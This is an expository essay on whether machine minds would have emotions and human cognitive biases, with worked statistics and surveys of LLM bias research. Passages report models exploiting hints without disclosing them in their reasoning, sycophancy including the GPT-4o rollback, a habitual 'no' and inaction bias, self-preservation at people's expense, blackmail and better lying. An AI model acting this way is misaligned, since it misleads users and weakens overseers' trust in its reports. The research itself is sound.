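Speed would reduce the need for interrupts. A machine that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person could finish an hour's reasoning in 3.6 seconds and then deal with the fire. Extra copies of the machine could keep watch while it reasoned. But if it had to deal with rivals as fast as itself, its surroundings would again change while it was thinking, which was Simon's reason for interrupts.

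Working out whether to think longer about an appointment itself takes time, and so does working out whether that calculation is worthwhile. At some point the machine needs a rule that it applies without further thought. It also needs to value some things more than others already, because reasoning alone cannot rank two outcomes. Damasio's patient could list reasons indefinitely but seemed to lack a quick sense of how little they mattered.

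Jhaveri and colleagues think emotion-like states could do this better than a fixed procedure. They draw on a theory that human feelings signal how fast we are progressing towards a goal, so that frustration prompts us to try another approach. Moods also depend on context that simple formulas leave out. This is a good argument against simple formulas, but a machine could also learn a neutral estimate of its progress that uses just as much context. Jhaveri and colleagues accept that such a procedure might work better, but they still expect emotion-like states in models trained on human text, because people rarely describe decisions without mentioning emotion.

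Zare also argues that a model can ignore a written warning or contradict it in later text, while a flat battery stops a robot regardless of its reasoning. On this view, nothing can matter to a machine unless it has variables that actually affect its ability to keep running. Zare adds that such a machine might be dangerous, since it could try to preserve itself even when that harms people. An engineer who only wants reliable interrupts can more safely put the alarm outside the model and let it halt the work directly.

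### Adjusting the controls

People have little direct control over their emotions. A machine with such control could suppress fear on an icy road and restore it before making an investment. It could also end its alarm as soon as the danger had passed.

The same access would let it remove an emotional warning without fixing the problem behind it. Sotala warns about this kind of self-deception. An upload distressed that its friends might die could make itself believe they will always be alive, and then not want to correct the belief. As a precaution, Sotala suggests either proving mathematically that a change leaves the mind's goals intact or trying the change on copies first.

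The effects of adjusting a machine's emotions could be hard to predict. In Sofroniew and colleagues' steering experiments, making Claude more "loving" or "calm" also made it more likely to agree with users who were wrong. When one user claimed to paint the future, the model steered towards "loving" encouraged the delusion. Steering away from these emotions made the model harsher. A designer who made a machine calmer to prevent blackmail might therefore also make its advice worse.

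Some adjustments work much better. Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on 280 pairs of replies, teaching it to prefer the calm reply in each pair to the frustrated one. The share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, with no loss on tests of mathematics and reasoning. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that such training could in principle teach a model to hide a state that still affects its behaviour. In Gemma, the internal signs of negative emotion also declined, but Soligo and colleagues caution that for more capable models, removing the expression of distress without addressing its causes might not be enough.

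## Which human biases a machine would lack

A machine that never panicked could still be badly biased, because many errors of judgement have little to do with emotion. Sotala thinks a digital mind could overcome most, if not all, human biases. An upload would have to edit itself to do so, while an AGI "might never have the biases in the first place". This claim is hard to assess because "bias" has several meanings, and a machine could be free of bias in one sense but not in another.

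### What "bias" can mean

A cognitive bias is a tendency to depart from correct reasoning in one direction, so someone who guesses too high as often as too low is inaccurate but not biased. Lieder and Griffiths explain in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020) that the standard of correct reasoning usually comes from logic, probability theory or expected utility theory, in which the right choice is the action with the best results on average.

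Random inconsistency between judgements that ought to agree is a different fault from bias. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call it "noise" in their 2021 book of that name. When underwriters at an insurance company priced the same risks independently, two of them typically differed by 55%, far more than the company's executives had expected.

An inductive bias is the set of assumptions that leads a learner to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. It isn't necessarily a fault.

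In public debate, "bias" most often means unfair treatment of a group. Its members do worse than people in another group who are like them in every way that should matter.

A loan decision shows how these can come apart. Suppose that a bank's program estimates each applicant's chance of defaulting, and the bank lends to anyone below 5%. The applicants are 100 long-time residents and 100 recent immigrants. Each group contains 90 people with a 2% chance of defaulting and 10 people with a 52% chance. The residents have long credit histories, so the program can tell the safe borrowers from the risky ones. The immigrants have no credit history in the country, so the program gives every one of them the average for the group:

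$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 52\% = 7\%$$

The bank lends to 90 residents and no immigrants. The program isn't noisy, because the same application always gets the same estimate. Its estimates aren't systematically wrong either, since about 7 of the 100 immigrants really would default. Yet the bank has turned away about 90 safe borrowers because people like them have short records, and many would call that unfair.

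A human loan officer whose decisions depend on his mood might have the opposite fault. He may refuse safe applicants at random but equally often in both groups, so his decisions are noisy without favouring either group. The officer and the program both assume that people with similar records will behave similarly, which is an inductive bias.

Noise is the easiest of these for a machine to avoid. A program without built-in randomness gives the same answer to the same input every time, and if it uses randomness, its operator can average many runs. Averaging doesn't remove a cognitive bias, though. If a program overestimates every risk by 3 percentage points, the average estimate from a thousand copies will also be 3 points too high.

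### Where human biases come from

Some biases arise because people can't do all the thinking that a perfect answer would take. In Herbert Simon's example, a chess player would have to consider about 10¹²⁰ possible continuations to be certain of choosing the best move, so the player has to settle for a good one. Everyday reasoning has the same problem, according to *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder et al., 2017). The work needed for exact reasoning grows exponentially with the number of facts. A hundred facts that could each be true or false have about 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need 40 trillion years.

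Anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay too close to a starting number, is a well-established bias. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) gave people five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and the median answer was 512. Other people saw the same numbers in descending order, and their median answer was 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. People seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by too little. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) tested other anchoring questions at 36 sites and found large effects.

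Other biases come from rules that work well in one environment and badly in another. This is how the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer explains much of what looks like base-rate neglect, the habit of ignoring how common something is. Suppose 1% of women at a screening have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm to 9.6% of healthy women. Most people greatly overestimate the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. The answer is easier to see with counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, as do about 95 healthy women. The chance is therefore 8 in 103, or about 8%.

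Gigerenzer argues that people evolved to learn from cases they met one by one, and that percentages are a recent invention. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined the results of many experiments and found that about 4% of people answered such questions correctly when given percentages, and about 24% when given counts. The format matters, but about three quarters of people still got it wrong with counts, so an unfamiliar format can't be the whole explanation.

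A third group of biases may exist because false beliefs can be socially useful. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves to deceive others better, since someone who believes his own boast shows no signs of lying. The psychologist Robert Kurzban argues that an inflated view of one's prospects helps to attract allies. In a survey by Ola Svenson (1981), 93% of American drivers rated themselves as more skilful than the median driver. At most half can be above the median on any single measure, although drivers may disagree about what skill is. Many later studies have found the same tendency for other desirable traits.

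Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think reasoning evolved mainly for producing arguments and judging those of other people. They therefore expect people to check their own arguments less carefully than other people's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. People solved logic problems and explained their answers, then judged answers and arguments that supposedly came from somebody else, though one was their own. Of the people who didn't notice, more than half rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it if it was invalid, so they were able to find flaws they hadn't looked for when they first gave the argument.

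These explanations can overlap. Overconfidence, for instance, could help people win allies and also result from a failure to think of enough ways they might be wrong.

### When it pays to stop thinking

Lieder and colleagues show that anchoring can result from using time well, even though it looks like a plain mistake. In their model, a person starts from the anchor and considers small random changes to the estimate. They accept any change that makes the estimate more plausible, given what they know, and occasionally one that makes it less plausible. After enough steps, the anchor no longer influences the estimate.

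If $a$ is the anchor, $x$ is the correct value and $r$ is the fraction of the gap that remains after each step, the average bias after $t$ steps is at most

$$B_t = (a - x)\,r^{t}$$

Each step takes the same time as the last but removes less of the error. The person should therefore stop once another step would cost more than it gains. In a simplified version of the model that ignores random variation between estimates, the best number of steps is the one that minimises error and cost together:

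$$t^{*} = \arg\min_t \big[\,|a - x|\,r^{t} + c\,t\,\big]$$

Here $c$ is the penalty for one step, in the same units as the error. Lieder and colleagues mention the example of estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest. People often start from 100 °C and adjust downwards. The correct answer is about 70 °C, so the initial gap is 30 degrees. If each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining gap and the penalty is 1 degree, another step is worth taking as long as the gap is more than 5 degrees.

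| Cost of one adjustment, in degrees of error | Best number of adjustments | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 19.2 degrees |
| 1 | 9 | 4.0 degrees |
| 0.1 | 19 | 0.43 degrees |
| 0.01 | 29 | 0.05 degrees |

From the second row on, cutting the resources each step takes to a tenth adds ten steps and reduces the bias to roughly a tenth. The bias approaches zero as those resources do, but it doesn't disappear as long as a step takes any. People can't apply this rule exactly, because they would have to know how far they are from the answer. Lieder and colleagues assume that people settle on a number of steps that works well on average for problems of that kind.

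Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) tested the theory in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*. Volunteers studied a bus timetable and ten earlier departures, then predicted when a passenger would catch the bus. They could earn up to 100 points for each prediction, but in some rounds they lost 30 points for every second they took, and in some they lost 10 points for every unit of error. The table shows how far, on average, they moved from their starting point towards the correct answer.

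| Penalty | Volunteers' own starting point | Starting point from the experimenters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| For errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| For time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| For both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

As the theory predicts, people adjusted more when errors were penalised and less when taking time was penalised. The size of the first effect is unclear for the experiment with supplied starting points, because the paper's text reports that penalising errors raised the average adjustment from 31.2% to 34.2%, while the table's figures imply a rise from about 27% to 38%. The percentages also exaggerate the bias. The delays were partly random, so even a perfect forecaster would have predicted too little delay for the latest buses and too much for the most punctual. The differences between the rows are therefore better evidence than the percentages themselves.

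The theory is less able to explain why people use irrelevant anchors at all. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, a wheel of fortune stopped at either 10 or 65, and people then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. Lieder and colleagues reply that a number in a question is normally a clue, because people who ask questions usually try to be relevant. That is reasonable, but it gives the bias a different cause. A machine that mistook the number for evidence would still be influenced by it, however long it thought.

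Lieder and colleagues note that diminishing returns also occur in many methods that computers use to improve an estimate step by step. An earlier paper on the model, *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (2012), points out that people and machines both have to approximate, because exact probabilistic reasoning is infeasible in all but the simplest cases.

Faster hardware helps much less when the work grows exponentially. If each added true-or-false fact doubles the number of combinations, a machine with a million times more computing power can handle only about 20 more facts. A superintelligence might show almost no anchoring on questions that people find hard and still need rough shortcuts for harder ones.

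### Why every learner needs some bias

A machine with unlimited computing power would still have an inductive bias, and it couldn't learn without one. David Wolpert proved a version of this in 1996, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Loosely speaking, if any two learning methods are compared across every pattern the world could follow, each makes fewer errors than the other on unseen cases for the same number of patterns. Such results are called "no-free-lunch" theorems.

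The result holds even when one method looks absurd. Cross-validation, a standard technique for choosing between learning methods, sets some data aside and picks the method that predicts them best. Wolpert compared it with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the method that predicts them worst. The two do equally well when averaged over every possible pattern.

For example, a bank that has seen many borrowers must predict whether two new applicants, Ana and Ben, will repay. There are four possibilities: both repay, only Ana does, only Ben does, or neither does. If the bank predicts that both will repay, it gets two, one, one or no predictions right, for an average of one. Any other prediction gets the same four scores in a different order. The bank can do better than chance only if it considers some of the four possibilities more likely than others. It can't use the earlier borrowers to judge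 which ones are more likely unless it assumes that new borrowers will resemble old ones.

A learner with no inductive bias would make no assumption about how past cases relate to new ones. It could remember every borrower it had seen and still have no basis for predicting anything about the next one. Legg and Hutter's preference for simple rules, which favours 10 over 58 as the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, is also an inductive bias.

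The Santa Fe Institute, where Wolpert worked, traces the idea behind the No Free Lunch theorem to the philosopher David Hume, who observed in the 18th century that past experience can't guarantee anything about the future. In practice, some methods still work better than others. The theorem gives every possible pattern equal weight, and almost all of those patterns are as disorderly as a long series of coin tosses. Our world appears to be much more regular, so methods that look for regularity do well in it. Wolpert's review *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) also covers "free lunch" theorems, about special settings in which one method does have an advantage from the start.

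Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, object to a different assumption of the theorems, that a learning method takes in only data and so must have any bias built in. Many standard methods also need a model, which the user chooses for each problem and which contains the assumptions. Such a method can be justified as a good way to learn if the model is suitable, which explains how one method can be better than another despite Wolpert's theorem. The inductive bias remains, but the model makes it visible and lets people argue about it.

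A superintelligence would therefore have assumptions that don't follow from its data. They might be better than ours or suit a wider range of problems, but eliminating this kind of bias is not a sensible goal.

### When a biased estimate is more accurate

Inductive biases can be too strong as well as too weak, and the right strength depends on how much data the learner has. Statisticians express this by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat{y}$ of some quantity $y$ into three parts:

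$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \hat{y})^2\big] = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{irreducible noise}$$

Bias is how far a learner's predictions are off on average. Variance is how much they would change if the learner had seen different data. Irreducible noise is unpredictability in the world itself, which no learner can remove. The inconsistency that Kahneman and his co-authors call "noise" belongs under variance.

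Suppose that a new drug lowers blood pressure by 2 points on average, with a variance of 9 between patients. A researcher who wants to estimate the average effect could use the mean of the patients tested so far. This estimate has no bias, and its variance is 9 divided by the number of patients. A sceptical colleague always halves the result, on the grounds that new drugs usually disappoint. Her estimate will average 1 instead of 2, which gives a squared bias of 1. But halving an estimate also divides its variance by four. With three patients, the expected squared errors are

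$$\text{mean: } \frac{9}{3} = 3, \qquad \text{half the mean: } 1 + \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{9}{3} = 1.75$$

These figures include no irreducible noise, because the average effect is a fixed number. Anyone predicting the next patient's response would have to add 9 to both.

| Patients tested | Expected squared error of the mean | Expected squared error of half the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.75 |
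| 6 | 1.50 | 1.38 |
| 7 | 1.29 | 1.32 |
| 300 | 0.03 | 1.01 |

The sceptic does better than her colleague with up to six patients and worse with seven or more. With 300, her error is more than 30 times as large as his or hers. More data reduce variance but not a fixed bias, so the bias eventually stops helping and becomes harmful. A flexible learner would become less sceptical as results came in. In this example, the best factor to multiply the mean by is 0.57 with three patients and 0.99 with 300.

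Her scepticism helps only because the drug's true effect is small. If the effect were 20 points, halving the mean of three patients would raise the expected squared error from 3 to about 101. In practice, Wolpert's theorem means that a bias that reduces error in some situations will increase it in others.

The example also exposes a weakness in Sotala's argument. He cites *Homo Heuristicus*, a 2009 paper by Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton, for the idea that mental shortcuts make the best possible use of human computing resources. But Gigerenzer and Brighton make the stronger claim that a simple rule can be more accurate than a complex one even when computing power is unlimited, because a complex rule fits the random variation in a small sample. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) compared methods on 20 problems, such as judging which of two cities is larger. Multiple regression, which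 weighs all the clues, fitted the original data slightly better than a simple rule that used only the best clue distinguishing the two options. On new cases, the simple rule was right 71% of the time and regression 68%.

More data might make such a rough rule obsolete, but more computing power wouldn't. A machine that had read the records of every patient in the world would have little need for rough rules about common diseases. It would still need them for a disease that appeared last week, and for judging the intentions of a rival it had met once.

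### How far intelligence removes bias

Sotala's evidence that limited computing power causes some biases came from a 1998 study by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, who found less overconfidence and hindsight bias among more intelligent people. But the seven studies in their later paper, *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), found no correlation between cognitive ability and many classic biases. These included anchoring, base-rate neglect, the sunk-cost effect (continuing with something because of the money or effort already spent on it) and myside bias (favouring evidence for one's own opinion). A further experiment found that more able people did avoid some other biases, such as judging an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. Stanovich's group also compared students' views on 15 political questions and found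 that myside bias was no smaller among the more able on any of them.

Experimental design explains part of this. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* explains that many of these biases are largely independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of a question. For example, one patient might learn that 90% of people survive an operation and another that 10% die. A patient who sees only one version has no reason to notice that the wording matters. But across broader sets of tests, rationality and the ability to solve new problems are positively correlated, as Burgoyne and colleagues note in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (2021).

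Students at one university also differ very little in ability compared with the gap between a person and a superintelligence, so the findings don't prove that far more computing power would leave these biases untouched. They do suggest that being able to find a mistake isn't enough to avoid it. For example, in a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Almost anyone can do the sum that exposes the error, but many people never think to do it.

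Sotala makes a good but incomplete case that a machine could avoid biases that come from limited computation. In his example, people asked how much a company will grow in five years tend to answer an easier question, how fast it has grown so far. A machine could take that quick answer as a first guess and then check whether the market is nearly saturated or a competitor has appeared. If checking takes little enough computation, it could do so every time, without waiting for a sign that the guess is wrong. But spare computing power isn't enough, because somebody has to design or train the machine to check.

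His case is weaker for rules that suit a different environment. A machine would have no instincts from human prehistory unless it was an upload or had learned them from people. But its rules would suit the data and tasks it learned from, and they could fail in the same way when conditions changed. Its advantage is that once somebody notices the change, engineers can retrain it in weeks or months, while evolution takes thousands of years.

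Sotala discusses the human bias of treating other minds as if they were human. An AGI might not have that bias, but he concedes that it might also start without any efficient way of predicting people. It would then misjudge them in less familiar ways. An upload that had edited itself heavily might likewise lose its intuitive sense of how ordinary people behave.

A machine has no need to find a mate or impress its neighbours, so it would lack some of the human reasons for favouring socially useful beliefs. Sotala expects a mind without this bias to be "immensely more effective" at finding correct theories. However, a machine that developers rewarded for persuading or pleasing people would have a similar incentive to favour convincing conclusions over true ones, and language models do acquire biases in training. The incentive might affect what the machine told people more than what it believed.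 In Trivers's account, self-deception is useful because human liars give themselves away. A machine that could state a falsehood without any outward sign wouldn't need to believe it, so it might be less biased than a person and also better at lying.

Whether a machine lacks a bias also depends on the standard used to judge its reasoning. Stanovich and West (1999), in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, examined the principle that the better people understand a rule of reasoning, the more they tend to follow it. If that holds, a rule that the most able and reflective people reject after hearing the arguments may be a bad one. Similarly, a superintelligence that departed from a textbook standard might have found a fault in that standard. People would struggle to distinguish this from an ordinary bias, especially if they couldn't follow its argument.

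Human groups partly make up for the biases of their members. Moshman and Geil (1998) gave students a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9% solved it alone, but 75% of small groups did. This fits Mercier and Sperber's theory, since each person quickly found flaws in what the others said. A thousand identical copies of a machine would gain much less from such a discussion, because they would tend to make the same mistakes and find the same arguments convincing. To get useful disagreement, their operator would have to make them differ, for example by training them on different data.

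## Biases that machines acquire from data and training

A language model lacks some of the causes of human bias, but training can give it similar biases in other ways. It learns to imitate human writing. Developers then reward it for answers that people like and for scores that only roughly measure what the developers want.

### How training can create a bias

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, so it tends to reproduce the most common patterns in that text, as Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. If people who have just seen a high number tend to write down high estimates, a model that predicts their writing well will do the same.

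A model that only imitated people would be about as biased as they are. Rewarding it for approval can make it worse than the people who judge it. Developers typically show raters pairs of answers, work out from their choices how much reward each kind of answer deserves, and train the model to earn more. Suppose a user states a false belief, which the model can either accept or correct. If raters prefer the agreeable answer 60% of the time, perhaps because many of them don't know that the belief is false, the usual formula gives that answer an advantage in reward of

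$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

Developers also limit how far training can move the model from its earlier behaviour. With a limit of strength $\beta$, the model does best by multiplying its original odds of agreeing by $e^{0.41/\beta}$. If it used to agree half the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the new odds are about 58 to 1, so the raters' mild preference for agreement leads the model to agree 98% of the time.

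Scoring can bias a model even when no human rates its answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 25% sure of an answer earns a quarter of a point on average by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt, so training on such scores favours confident guesses. The result looks like human overconfidence, but it comes from the marking scheme. If the tests deducted a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose half a point on average.

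### Doing nothing and saying no

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by doing nothing. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Their first experiment gave 22 dilemmas to the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine were choices between self-interest and the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

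In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In the other nine, they were more altruistic than people, but this seems to depend on whether altruism required action. For example, someone who hates a job that helps many people can be altruistic by staying in it, while someone offered such a job would have to accept it. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time in both cases. The four models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. With equal numbers of both cases, the models would choose altruism about 75% of the time, and their whole lead over people would come from the cases where altruism meant doing nothing.

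In a second experiment, with 474 people and reworded dilemmas, most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, a bias that people didn't share. A model with this bias could answer "no" to both "Should I tell her?" and "Should I keep it from her?", which is contradictory advice. A third experiment, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. 404 Media reports that switching between "yes" and "no" versions of a question shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7.

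Those models date from 2024 or earlier. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight others, some of them newer, on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down if the driver asks, and in the second, the friend will do it unless the driver objects. A model whose advice aims to end the deer's suffering should tell the driver to ask in the first version and to keep quiet in the second. Lee and colleagues count advice to keep quiet in both as omission bias.

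| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion weights | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

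In all three model families with two sizes, the larger model showed less omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the least, but it often recommended action in both versions, which is just as inconsistent. Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which moral theories disagree, so the rates would be lower for ordinary questions. On a random sample of all their scenarios, the average was 17% instead of 30%. Inaction also always corresponds to the answer "no" in this test, so a model with a habit of saying "no" would appear to have omission bias.

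### Which stage of training is responsible

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes Cheung and colleagues' fourth experiment, which compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained further as a chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases. The version trained only to predict text did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. Simple imitation of people therefore doesn't explain these two biases.

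In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) came closer to the opposite conclusion for a broader set of 32 biases. They used two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which had learned to predict text from different sources and are normally trained further on different collections of instructions and model answers. They trained each model on each collection three times, with different random settings, and scored every resulting model on all 32 biases.

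Versions of the same original model had more similar biases than versions that shared only the later training data. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how clearly groups separate, grouping by original model scored 0.104 and grouping by later data scored 0.028. Even the higher score is low, so the groups overlapped heavily. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained also separated more clearly by original model than by later data. Later training could also bring out a bias that had hardly been visible. OLMo's tendency to judge invalid arguments by whether their conclusions are believable rose from 0.00 to 0.53, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

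The two studies don't necessarily conflict. In the later training, Itzhak and colleagues only showed the models good answers. Chatbot training usually also rewards answers that people prefer, which may create biases that examples alone don't. Cheung and colleagues compared Llama only before and after the whole process, so they couldn't tell which step caused the biases.

### Thinking for longer

If machine biases came from hasty judgement, more reasoning should reduce them. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this on seven models from four families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The 30 test scenarios covered six biases and came from a benchmark of 30,000 cases. Each had a neutral version and a version with an irrelevant addition. In a test of anchoring, one copy of a model may have to decide, as a manager, how much of a budget to allocate.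 Another copy gets the same task after the question "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" The score is the shift in the average answer as a fraction of the whole scale, and is positive if people would shift in the same direction.

All seven models showed anchoring, with an average score of 0.16, or about one and a half steps on an 11-point scale. They also showed a framing effect, responding differently when the same outcome was described as a gain or a loss, but in the opposite direction to people, with an average score of −0.34. Every model also leaned the opposite way on three other biases, including loss aversion and the sunk-cost effect, but with only five scenarios per bias, those results could be chance. A test designed to find human biases might find none in such a model, even though irrelevant wording changes its decisions.

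Models that reasoned before answering were no less biased than comparable ones that didn't, and the bias didn't fall reliably as they used more tokens. But they reasoned only briefly. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 620 of the 8,192 tokens available, and GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120. We therefore can't tell from this experiment what effect thousands of tokens of careful checking would have.

Earlier studies conflict on whether stronger models resist anchoring. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning models were less susceptible, and one in which anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were told to ignore the anchor. Confidence may matter more than capability. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes work in which models could resist an anchor when they were confidently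 wrong, while unsure models were swayed even when they were right.

The newest systems still show anchoring bias. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) measured effects of 9.6 points for Claude Fable 5, 15.0 for Sonnet 5, 26.0 for Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 is larger and generally more capable than Sonnet 5, so the bias doesn't simply shrink as models improve. Among the Claude and GPT models with a sunk-cost result, Opus 5 also had the largest effect, at 15.0 points, while the others ranged from 3.6 to 8.0.

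Other faults diminish slowly or unevenly. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) examined response bias, a tendency to favour one part of a rating scale whatever the question. More capable models showed less of it, but even the best showed more than people do. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 models on 13 tasks from human psychology and found that larger models did not consistently resemble people more closely.

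Some of these measurements may partly reflect the format of the test. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". This sensitivity makes it harder to identify which bias a model has. It is also a flaw in itself, because moral advice should not depend on how the options are labelled.

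### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. It is the closest machine counterpart to the beliefs people hold because they win allies, since a model gains reward by sharing the rater's opinions. But a person usually stays loyal to one group, while a model can agree with a socialist in one conversation and a libertarian in the next. A sycophantic model may also answer correctly when the user expresses no opinion, so its errors don't always come from a lack of knowledge.

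*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces the early research. Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, so in this case greater capability made the bias worse. Sharma and colleagues showed that five AI assistants matched users' views, yielded to users on matters of fact and copied their mistakes. They also found that, in the human ratings developers train on, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater would prefer.

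The best-known case of sycophancy came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and that this and other changes had weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in automated tests, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the company's pre-release checks tested specifically for sycophancy.

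Since then, researchers have measured sycophancy in several ways, and the rates they report depend heavily on the definition. *SycEval* (Fanous et al., 2025) challenged three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions and counted sycophancy in 58% of cases. In about three quarters of those, the model changed a wrong answer to a right one. It gave up a correct answer in only 15% of all cases. By this measure, a model that never changed its answers would have shown no sycophancy but made more mistakes.

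In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers more highly. If developers train models on such ratings, they will keep reinforcing behaviour that misleads users.

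In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer versions had error rates roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher on factual and medical tasks and were more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad.

### Stated reasons and actual reasons

A model's written reasoning often omits what biased its answer, which makes the bias harder to correct. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, either gave models example questions whose right answer was always option A or suggested a wrong answer to them. These hints lowered accuracy by up to 36% across 13 tasks. The models produced detailed, plausible explanations for the wrong answers but almost never mentioned the hints.

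Models trained to reason at length disclose what influenced their answers more often than other models do, but still not reliably. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chen and colleagues then rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. It learned to exploit the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

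People do much the same. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

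Shoppers explain a choice after making it, but a reasoning model writes its reasons first and then uses them as input, so they can affect the answer. When a model can't solve a problem without writing down intermediate steps, its answer must depend at least partly on those steps. Hints are a hard test because a model can follow one without writing anything about it. An experimenter can measure a hint's effect by running the same model with and without it. This comparison isn't possible with a shopper, who would remember the first choice.

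### A million copies, one opinion

Agreement among a million copies of one model is much weaker evidence than agreement among a million people who reached the same conclusion independently, because the copies share most of their mistakes.

Suppose each of $N$ advisers makes errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. A correlation of 0 means that one adviser's error reveals nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together. The average of all their estimates is as accurate as the average from this many independent advisers:

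$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation between errors | Independent advisers that a million are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |

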